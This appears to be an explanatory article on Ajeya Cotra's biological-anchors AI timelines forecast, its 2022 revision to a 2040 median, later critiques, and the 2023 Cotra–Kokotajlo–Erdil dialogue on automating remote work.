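# Ajeya Cotra's 2022 AI timelines update and the 2023 dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

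## The 2020 forecast that Cotra later revised

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or impact. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, produced one of the most detailed. Her median date for "transformative AI", the year by which she gave it a 50% chance of arriving, was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, keeping the forecast's structure but changing several inputs. In November 2023 she published a written dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the AI company OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, about a related milestone, the automation of remote work. Her median for that was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40.

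### Why a grantmaker wanted a date

Open Philanthropy funds work on reducing the risk from advanced AI, among other causes. In May 2021, Cotra told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that the right way to spend that money depends on how soon transformative AI might arrive. The most important threshold was a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of it arriving within 10 to 20 years. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance within 20 years was at least 10%, which is why the year 2036 often appears in these forecasts.

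If the case for an early date held up, Open Philanthropy would put more into AI risk relative to other causes. It could also back more specific projects, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and roughly what kind of model they would use. If Cotra had found no plausible way for the technology to arrive within 30 years, slower investments would have looked better, such as working with high-school students or talking to people whose children might become AI researchers.

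Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution. She measured this as economic growth about ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She defined TAI by its effect to avoid arguments about whether the software would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings.

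Such a loose definition is hard to forecast directly, so she used a proxy. She forecast when somebody could afford to train a single model that would bring about the transition once many copies of it were deployed. She thought a virtual worker that could do what a human remote worker does, about as well and as cheaply, would be enough.

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong in September 2020 and warned that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report stayed a draft; she told Filan that she was sick of working on it by then, and that people she respected worried a more official-looking version might encourage investment in AI capabilities. It was still influential. Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that its method was the biggest input to his own timelines that did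 not rest on trusting other people.

### From a brain to a training requirement

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil had already used biology to forecast AI. They estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a machine with that much power became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this left out most of the cost, which is finding a program that makes such a computer behave like a mind. Current AI developers find that program through training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a great many examples.

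Even so, her method starts with the brain. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and 1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros. The simple version of the argument is that the brain has up to about 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is worth a few operations at most. More computation may happen inside the neurons, but synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do a lot of it to change the total.

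Cotra next settled on a model ten times the brain's size, running at about 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much material as a person would in one second. Human designs tend to be worse than nature's by some measures (a camera compared with an eye, for example), which is a reason to assume a model bigger than the brain. But a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. The estimate is uncertain by several factors of ten in either direction.

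From there, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many parameters such a model would have. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process, and she expected that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to match human speed. Her central estimate was about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

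More parameters need more training examples. Cotra took the relationship from scaling laws, regularities that researchers had measured in existing models, and guessed that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The whole requirement is then a product:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the model's FLOP per subjective second, $P$ is its number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, with $K$ about 1,700 and $\alpha$ about 0.8. $H$ is the length of one example in subjective seconds.

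Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and one hour of play per example. That gives about 6.5e10 examples, or 2e25 FLOP in total, which she priced at $200 million. Given that price, she was not surprised that nobody had built such a model by 2020.

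### Effective horizon length

The troublesome term is $H$, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is the average amount of subjective time a model must work through before it gets feedback from one training example. In the examples she gave Filan, a language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word, while a model playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. A student can spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. For an animal's genes, feedback comes only when the animal has reproduced or failed to.

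Her argument for a long horizon began with how inefficiently models learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Since the standard training algorithms showed no sign of producing that efficiency, researchers might have to train a model on learning itself ("meta-learning"), where each training example is a whole episode of learning a new skill. Natural selection seems to have produced human learning that way, with feedback about once a generation. Taken naively, this argument suggests a horizon of months or years.

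But the horizon could turn out much shorter. Human supervisors can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the final result, and long chains of reasoning can be split into short steps that a model learns separately. Skills learned over minutes may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota was an encouraging example. It reached strong play with a horizon of only about two minutes, even though games last about 20, because its excellent fast-paced tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

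How these considerations average out is very sensitive to assumptions. In one simple model, Cotra gave a fixed share of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on. A share of 80% produced an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% produced 4.4 years. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and split it into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand:

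- Short: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a middle value of about 32 seconds.
- Medium: 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a middle value of about 8.8 hours.
- Long: 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years), with a middle value of about one year.

Each factor of ten within a range is equally likely, so 32 seconds is the median of its range. Cotra later called it the mean, which is true only on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of that range is about 145 seconds.

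Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a plain-language account by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts everything in the formula except the horizon at roughly 1e30 FLOP per second of horizon. Multiplying that figure by each of the three middle horizon values gives results within a factor of about three of Cotra's own medians, which she calculated by combining whole probability distributions.

### Six anchors and their weights

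Besides the brain-sized network, Cotra used three other biological quantities as possible guides to the training requirement, and she gave each of the six "anchors" a probability of being the right one.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Years for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 |
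| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 1e31 | 20% | 3 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 3e33 | 10% | 3 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% | 2 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 1e38 | 15% | 2 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 2 |

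The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. The weights from the lifetime anchor to the long horizon add up to 80%, which was Cotra's credence that scaling up 2020 methods would suffice at a large but not astronomical cost. She could see how someone might put it at a third, but not much lower.

The weights are the most subjective part of the exercise, as Cotra told Filan, and most of the criticism she received was about them. One of her own adjustments was also contentious. She gave almost no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 1e27. If transformative AI needed so little compute, she reasoned, some company would already have built it, or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close to it. People who expected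 AI within five years replied that she trusted markets too much. Their objection has some merit, because the adjustment counts against their view from the start, though it does not exclude it.

### When someone could afford it

The other half of the forecast concerns money. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, which she considered optimistic at the time, and that this amount would double about every 2.5 years. At the 2020 price, the medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output, so any forecast date in this century depends on the assumed trends.

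The forecast depended partly on how much developers would be willing to spend on training. AlphaStar's training had cost about $1 million, and Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Algorithmic progress, or better methods that reach the same performance with less computation, was the input she had studied least. Her main evidence was a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower gains for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimize directly for something nobody had trained yet. She mostly used halving times of 2 to 3 years, with 3.5 for the lifetime anchor.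 According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress proved faster than she had estimated.

These rates give a handy rule for turning a factor of cost into years. As illustrative arithmetic (Cotra's model is more complicated), hold spending fixed, let the price of computation halve every 2.5 years and let the training requirement halve every 3. The first trend cuts the dollar cost 1.32-fold a year and the second 1.26-fold, so together they cut it about 1.66-fold. Then

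$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{cost factor})}{\ln(1.66)}$$

A horizon 1,000 times longer makes training 1,000 times more expensive, which on these assumptions delays the forecast date by about 13.6 years. A tenfold increase delays it by about 4.5 years. If spending also doubles every two years, the delay from the thousandfold increase shrinks to about 8 years. Very large disagreements about the training requirement can therefore lead to fairly modest disagreements about dates. These estimates become inaccurate over long periods because Cotra assumed that all these trends would eventually level off. For the short-horizon anchor, for example, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the training requirement by at most a factor of about 100.

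### The 2020 results

Combining the two halves gives the probability, for each year, that somebody can afford the required training run. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarized the 2020 results as about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, roughly in line with her overall view at the time. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, cites the report's own best guesses as 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. The difference between 15% and 18% is small compared with the range Cotra thought defensible, which was 2% to 45% by 2036, with plausible medians from 2040 to 2090.

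Some accounts, including those of Astral Codex Ten and Epoch AI, give the median as 2052, which was the model's output before Cotra rounded it to 2050. She told Filan that her spreadsheet actually put it at 2053. According to Epoch AI, she rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model estimated when one very large training run would become affordable, whereas Cotra wanted a date for TAI, which could come later if suitable data or training environments were lacking, or sooner if several specialized systems did the job together. She judged that these considerations roughly canceled out and left her forecast at 2050.

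## The August 2022 update and its reasons

Cotra posted her revised forecast in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She said her views had changed gradually over two years, and that most of the changes came from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. She expected the new numbers to be volatile.

| Chance that TAI has arrived | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast | Average chance per year since the row above (2022 forecast) |
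|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 2.5% (from 2022) |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 1.25% |
| 35% | between 2036 and 2050 | 2036 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 3.75% |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 | 1% |

For 2036, the year Open Philanthropy cared about most, her probability went from 15% to 35%. Cotra expressed the size of that change as a ratio of odds:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} = 3.05$$

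In other words, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times more likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. That is moderate evidence, but it moved the date a lot because the original odds were neither very low nor very high.

### A lower bar and a shorter horizon

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up AI research many times over and produce better AI that would automate the rest of science. In her simplified example, human researchers need ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, but only one if they suddenly get AI systems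 that can do AI development and make the field move ten times faster.

One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so this change reduced the size of the model she thought necessary. It also affected her estimate of the effective horizon length. In 2020 she had argued for a long horizon because she thought models would need to learn new skills efficiently. She still thought that ability would take a lot of compute to train, but she now doubted that the first transformative models would need it.

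Cotra thought AI development was unusually suited to models that learn inefficiently. They could train on all the public code on the internet, companies' private code, recordings of programmers' keystrokes and exercises written by slightly smaller models. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed attempts behind the experiment. Machine learning also has a fairly well-defined set of small changes to try, such as tweaks to a model's architecture or optimization algorithm, and a system can test many of them by brute force. Cotra still expected AI to eventually learn entirely new skills efficiently, but only after cruder coding models had sped up AI research.

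She did not think existing models had shown such learning. A language model that sees two English sentences with French translations can translate a third, but a bilingual person would also catch on immediately, so the example involves very little learning. She was also unimpressed by EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from about two hours of play each. It used that time to learn how a game's world behaves, which she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. A reader objected that the person would already have years of experience with moving objects. Cotra said she would be persuaded by a model that trained on many games and then learned an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours.

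Her third change followed from the first two. Even the short-horizon anchor, with its middle value of 32 seconds, used a much longer horizon than a language model's one second or so. She now gave significant weight to a "GPT-N" anchor, in which training takes about as much compute as scaling an ordinary language model up to the size of a brain. Developers could still add other kinds of training, provided these needed far less data. With the rest of the 2020 formula unchanged, a one-second horizon gives a requirement of about 1e30 FLOP. Under the 2020 forecast's conversion rule, this 32-fold reduction from the short-horizon anchor shortens the timeline by nearly seven years, though only for the share of her probability that moved to the new anchor.

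### Faster trends and a cheaper starting point

The 2020 report had extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending without modeling their causes. Cotra now wanted to model progress as a result of investment in research. If AI products made money before TAI arrived, investment would rise above its historical trend, and progress should too. AI systems might also do part of the research, adding to the effective workforce. She credited Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, with working out the details. When Davidson published a version of the model with this feedback in 2023, its median moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

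Cotra also updated because deep learning had not stalled in the two years after the report, which made her modestly more confident that scaling up 2020 methods would be enough. Another reason was that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Her method gave little guidance about such near-term results because it compared models with brains. For example, she wondered how well a mouse would code if breeders had selected mice for coding over millennia. She was unsure how much weight the benchmarks deserved and thought she might be giving them too little.

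The last reason was a plain correction. Her estimate that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 was too low on three counts, which Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set out:

- Cotra had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, but the A100, which came out in 2020, delivered 2 to 3 times more computation per dollar.
- She had used public rental prices, while big companies paid 2 to 3 times less.
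- She had assumed that training runs used about a third of a chip's theoretical capacity, and developers had since raised that to about half.

Together these give 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4 times more computation per dollar. By the conversion rule, that amounts to about 4.4 years if spending is held fixed, or about 2.6 years if spending doubles every two years. Although this item is last on Cotra's list, it accounts for a sizable part of a ten-year shift. She did not change the assumed rate of improvement.

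### Reasons for later dates, and claims she rejected

Some of the evidence pointed toward later dates, though Cotra thought it much weaker overall. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, whereas her formula assumed that data should grow more slowly. A model ten times larger would then need ten times the data instead of 6.3 times. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. As a rough illustration, if the two formulas agree at GPT-3's size, the Chinchilla formula requires about 4.4 times as much data as hers at the larger size. Under the conversion rule, this means a delay of about three years.

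She was also surprised by how little language models were being used commercially. She had hoped for assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either the models were less impressive than they looked, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had thought. A reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies were holding models back because they feared a public-relations disaster. The stock-market downturn had also hit technology companies hard, which made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely to her.

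Cotra remained unconvinced by several claims that people with short timelines often made, including that researchers would stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI far more general. A reader replied that the ability to automate AI development sounded like such a core. Cotra disagreed because coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work, and she expected them to take over more complex parts progressively, perhaps quickly, but not in one sudden jump.

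Cotra also thought TAI was unlikely to come from a cheap or small project. She put about a 15% chance on it costing less than $10 billion to train, and a similar chance on its developer being worth less than 2% of the largest technology company. A small laboratory could still develop TAI if it first grew into a very large company. She doubted that there would be an early "point of no return", after which nobody could change the outcome. She expected changing course to get steadily harder, but thought some drastic options, such as shutting down every data center, would remain until very late.

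### Biases and consequences

Cotra described social pressures that could bias her forecast in either direction. A large revision would make her 2020 forecast look unreasonable, so she had a motive to revise it too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, which made their decision to work on AI risk feel justified. For two years, people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, even though most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too early. She noticed that she was not very curious about those researchers' and economists' objections, and that she spent much more time imagining fast AI progress than slow progress. She did not know how to correct for any of this.

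The practical effects were small. In theory, an earlier date should move money toward AI risk and away from causes such as biological risk, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it did and was limited by its capacity to find and evaluate grants. Cotra expected to recruit people for AI safety more forcefully. She was also considering whether fairly limited AI systems could do a lot of safety research in the months before more dangerous ones appeared.

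### Objections from readers

Several readers noticed an odd pattern in the table's yearly probabilities, which start high, fall by half between 2026 and 2030, nearly triple, and then collapse after 2040. Cotra conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She defended the later drop, arguing that spending on training was rising fast because it had started low, and that each year of rapid growth brought another chance of reaching TAI. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars and could not keep increasing at that rate. A reader accepted this mechanism but pointed out that the numbers are only justified if the slowdown comes right around 2040, and that anyone unsure of the date should spread the drop over many years. That objection seems right, and it suggests that Cotra had considered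 her median more carefully than the rest of the distribution.

Another objection concerned the first and most important reason. Automating researchers speeds up research only if labor is the bottleneck, and this reader thought computation was often the tighter limit. The record scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks where results had beaten forecasts, came from fairly simple techniques and enormous amounts of computation. If half of the ten years in Cotra's example went to waiting for experiments to run, labor that worked ten times faster would cut the total to 5.5 years, not one. Someone else doubted that a search through small tweaks would lead to an explosive feedback loop, since it might find only the easy improvements. Neither objection rules out a large acceleration, but Cotra's tenfold figure was an illustration, not an estimate.

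The Chinchilla argument understandably confused people. The study had found a more efficient way to train models, and developers could still use the old one, so it was unclear how the discovery could delay anything. Whether it does depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra took the model's size from the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size needs, so a rule that demands more data increases the compute required. Someone who instead fixes a level of performance will find that reaching it takes less compute, and should expect AI sooner. The reader who had raised this question found it strange to trust the brain-sized model that much. Another added that animals get more data only by living longer or processing faster, so evolution may have built brains larger than a developer with plenty of data would need. These objections are strong because they make this reason for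 delay an artifact of the method.

One reader argued that governments could slow AI through regulation if they wanted to, because chip factories cost billions and are hard to hide, and that a 20-year delay would outweigh every other adjustment. Cotra's 2020 report explicitly excluded events that interrupt the normal course of research, so her dates assume that nobody deliberately stops it.

### How the inputs held up

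In a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, around the time of Cotra's update, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) about some of the quantities in her model. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's training requirements. The chance that somebody could afford the training run by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, which corresponds to a median of roughly 2090 for TAI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly, doubling every 8.4 years.

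The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates already exceeded that by July 2023. Cotra's revised figure for computation per dollar was also closer than theirs, although much of the gap was because the tournament had asked about retail prices. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. They predicted that the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition would halve every 1.6 years, while she assumed a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for TAI. Epoch AI's December 2022 estimate of the halving time for image recognition was about nine months.

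The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the input that mattered. In his 2026 retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Both had come close on spending and on the price of computation. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%, a threefold gain. As a result, effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. According to Alexander, Cotra's estimate was too low because she relied on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the savings, while methods at the frontier still had a lot of room to improve.

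The 2022 update did not directly correct this. Feedback from investment would have raised the rate somewhat, but Cotra gave no new figure for it, even though one reader asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year. The omission had a large effect, because over five years the difference between 30% and 200% annual growth compounds to a factor of about 65, seven times the size of her correction to the price of computation. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. Alexander found that this matched what people in the field had come to expect by 2026, but those expectations were also forecasts, so the match does not confirm the date.

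One reader of the retrospective suspected that social pressure had settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room for choice because she had only one suitable study. The reader pointed out that in the 2022 update Cotra had found half a dozen other ways to shorten the forecast. This shows that the model was flexible, but not that anyone deliberately adjusted it to reach a preferred date.

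### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In December 2025 the argument shifted from Cotra's numbers to her employer, Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had criticized her method since 2021. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting two bad beliefs control its funding and promoting them over saner ones. The first was a median of about 30 years to advanced AI, and his example was Cotra's report. The second was a chance of catastrophe below 10%, and his example was a report by Joe Carlsmith. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had held real power over grants before ChatGPT, and he said that tolerance of internal dissent would not count.

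One respondent agreed that 30 years and 10% fairly summarized the organization's views around 2020, but said these views had little effect on technical grants. Funders, the respondent explained, mostly wanted to act on the early and dangerous scenarios because those were easier to influence. Another pointed out that Karnofsky had justified prioritizing AI risk in 2016 by the chance that it would arrive within 20 years. A third cited Cotra's 2022 update and asked whether an organization that moves so far in the right direction within two years can be hopelessly broken.

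Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that conceding a 10% chance of early AI while treating later dates as the sensible default had made the danger seem less urgent, and that researchers had learned to write what funders wanted to read. A respondent countered that Yudkowsky's own record was no clearer. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and the respondent thought Yudkowsky's forecast would beat Cotra's only if AI capable of that arrived before about 2037. Yudkowsky answered that his position had been "I don't know", and that he had said which direction the error was in only because people pressed him.

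Cotra said in 2022 that a ten-year change in her median had not moved money between causes, because the median was not what limited spending on AI. She said this three years before the quarrel, which makes it useful evidence. It supports the defenders on the total amount spent, but it does not settle which researchers got the money or what they felt free to write, which were Yudkowsky's main complaints.

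## The November 2023 dialogue: why the three disagreed

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil together for three hours of written discussion, published as *AI Timelines*. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, but their forecasts were still decades apart. To make sure they were not just using words differently, Habryka had them answer two fairly precise questions. For the first, the remote-work question, they estimated the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

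The second question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177, too late to fit on the graph. Energy use would have to grow about 4.6% a year to reach that level by 2177, and about 41% a year to reach it within 20 years. Erdil was skeptical of arguments for the faster growth, however compelling they sounded, and the discussion soon returned to the topic of remote work.

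Thirteen years from 2023 is 2036, four years earlier than Cotra's 2022 median of 2040, but the two dates are for different milestones. The remote-work question is about what AI systems could do, whether or not anybody has deployed them, while her 2040 median was for an effect on economic growth. She may also have changed her mind a little, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

### Training mostly on short tasks

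Kokotajlo considered Cotra's model, with Davidson's additions, the best one available. In 2020 he had compared it with about half a dozen alternatives, including surveys of AI scientists and extrapolations of world output, and trusted them less. But he put the training requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did. He had lost much of his enthusiasm for the comparison with the human brain, and he thought a model could learn mostly from short tasks, with a little additional training on long ones.

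He gave an example. Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, each lasting one subjective second. It also trains on 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The total is

$$10^{14} \times 1 + 10^{8} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{14} \text{ subjective seconds}$$

The long tasks double the training compute. If all 100 trillion examples had lasted a million seconds, they would have multiplied it by a million. In Cotra's 2020 formula, the effective horizon length is about 2 seconds instead of 1 million. By the conversion rule given earlier, doubling the compute delays the forecast by about 1.4 years, and a millionfold increase delays it by about 27 years.

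The one-in-a-million ratio was Kokotajlo's guess, and he expected that making it work would take a few years of tinkering. The sum also covers only computation. Those 100 million long tasks contain about 3 million years of experience, and somebody has to design them and judge the results.

By then, Cotra agreed with most of this. She also saw language models plus engineering as the default route, and thought Kokotajlo was one of the few people whose 2020 views on how AI would be built, and how fast, had been better than hers. He felt they agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and she thought that was basically right.

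### Cotra's reasons for delay

One of Cotra's worries was in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt without further training. Kokotajlo said GPT-4 was far better at this than GPT-3. Cotra agreed, since GPT-4 could be taught the rules of an unfamiliar game and then play it, but she thought this skill, unlike its coding, was still well below human level. The evaluation group ARC Evals had built agents from language models, and they had struggled with tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

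She did not think this was fatal. Training already gives a language model a lot of knowledge about most human disciplines, so it has less to learn on the job, and developers can have it write down lessons and look them up later. But she expected these workarounds to require bigger models or more schlep, the dialogue's word for the tedious engineering and integration work needed to turn a capable model into a useful system.

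Cotra made a similar argument about robustness, the ability to cope with strange or deliberately misleading inputs. Five to ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for self-driving cars except in rare situations. The cars then needed larger vision systems and a lot of tinkering before they started to be viable. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents can make mistakes as long as they notice and recover from them. Cotra accepted that and said the question was whether getting there would take four years or more.

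Cotra added that uncertainty about any of these points favors "more than four years", because a date that close can't move much earlier. Erdil asked why the same reasoning did not apply to 20 years. She said it wasn't crazy to think it did, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over 20 years than over four. Her argument works well against someone who has forgotten to allow for delays, but less well against Kokotajlo, whose median already left a 50% chance of a longer wait.

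Kokotajlo did concede some of the argument about schlep. He had assumed that at least one company would pursue the fastest route to advanced AI with gusto, and he now thought he had been wrong. He said schlep and the companies' lack of conviction might well be the bottleneck for the next five years. He thought this would delay advanced AI by a few years but would not change the training requirement.

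Cotra also noted that products had developed slowly. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021, and since 2020 she had kept overestimating how well impressive lab results would translate into economic value. Kokotajlo concluded instead that products take time to find a market even when the underlying model is good enough. He said that if AI progress stopped, people would keep building applications on existing models, which might produce up to 100 times as much value by 2030. Erdil doubted that figure. He also thought that going from $1 billion of value a year to $100 billion is easier than going from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the speed of AI research was more like the harder step. Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected AI companies to use AI engineers long before the rest of the economy does, so slow consumer products are limited evidence about AI timelines.

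Deliberate slowdowns explained little of their disagreement. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year, and Cotra counted regulation and public-relations worries among the many things that might slow progress. Erdil thought such factors could be important but was more concerned about factors he had not thought of.

### What a tenfold engineer would do

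Kokotajlo did not think GPT-4 looked ten years and 10,000 times more training compute away from a system that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer and think ten times as fast. Cotra thought a gap of that size was roughly right, because a factor of 10,000 is less than two full generations of GPT and impressive lab results had often produced less economic value than she expected.

Habryka asked why such an engineer would help much if most progress came from buying more computation. Kokotajlo answered that about half of progress came from better algorithms. He worked on a capabilities team at OpenAI and thought its algorithmic progress could go something like ten times faster with these engineers. If that half speeds up tenfold and the other half stays the same, overall progress becomes 5.5 times faster. Erdil estimated that algorithms doubled effective compute about once a year, significantly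 slower than the growth in computation. If computation contributes two doublings for each one from algorithms, the same engineers make overall progress only four times faster.

Cotra doubted the tenfold figure. Each half-generation of GPT had required many kinds of hard work, such as handling long texts efficiently, splitting training across many chips and refining the trained model into a usable product. AI engineers could help with all of this, but she did not expect a tenfold gain from the first system that seemed to do an engineer's job. She thought that would come later, after people had changed their workflows around the system and it had helped to improve itself.

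The objection readers made to her 2022 update also applies here. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, making engineers ten times faster makes algorithmic research only 1.8 times faster. With Kokotajlo's even split, overall progress is then 1.4 times faster. His inside knowledge of the work gives his estimate some weight, but he was guessing about a system nobody had used.

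### Before or after the compute overhang

In 2023 companies could still scale up training quickly by spending more on chips that already existed. In the dialogue, this room for growth is called a compute overhang. Cotra expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, further growth would require more data centers, more chip factories and more of the machines that equip them, so progress would slow. She gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs before that slowdown, while Kokotajlo gave roughly 50%.

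Cotra called the difference between 25% and 50% literally one bit of evidence, meaning a factor of two, that one of them saw and the other didn't. The factor is actually three, or about 1.6 bits, because evidence multiplies odds, and the odds are 1:3 at 25% and 1:1 at 50%. This correction doesn't affect her point that it is easy to find that much evidence somewhere, and hard to argue about whether it is worth exactly that much.

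The overhang makes this small disagreement look large. On Cotra's numbers, the chance of automation averages about 6% a year for the first four years, then under 3% a year for the next nine, until the total reaches 50%. If she had put a 50% chance on automation during the overhang period, her median would have been 4 years, the same as Kokotajlo's. So a threefold difference in the odds is enough to produce the nine-year gap between their medians. Habryka suspected something like this when he said the graphs might exaggerate how much the two disagreed.

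### Hofstadter's law

Cotra also complained that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, Douglas Hofstadter's joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law itself. Erdil said the same about Cotra's timetable. Their medians fit this pattern, roughly tripling at each step from Kokotajlo's 4 years to Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how to correct for the law. Erdil multiplied his estimates, as he would for any project unless he had a strong reason not to. Kokotajlo added about three years. He thought the law was basically the planning fallacy, which affects people who imagine a series of steps and overlook what can go wrong, and that it should not affect people who extend a trend. For example, he thought people projecting decades of improvement in computer chips would not halve the slope of the line because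 things always take longer than expected. In his view, long AI timelines rested mainly on trends and short ones on imagined steps, so only the short ones needed stretching. He could easily see automation happening in 2025, so he doubled the wait to get 2027.

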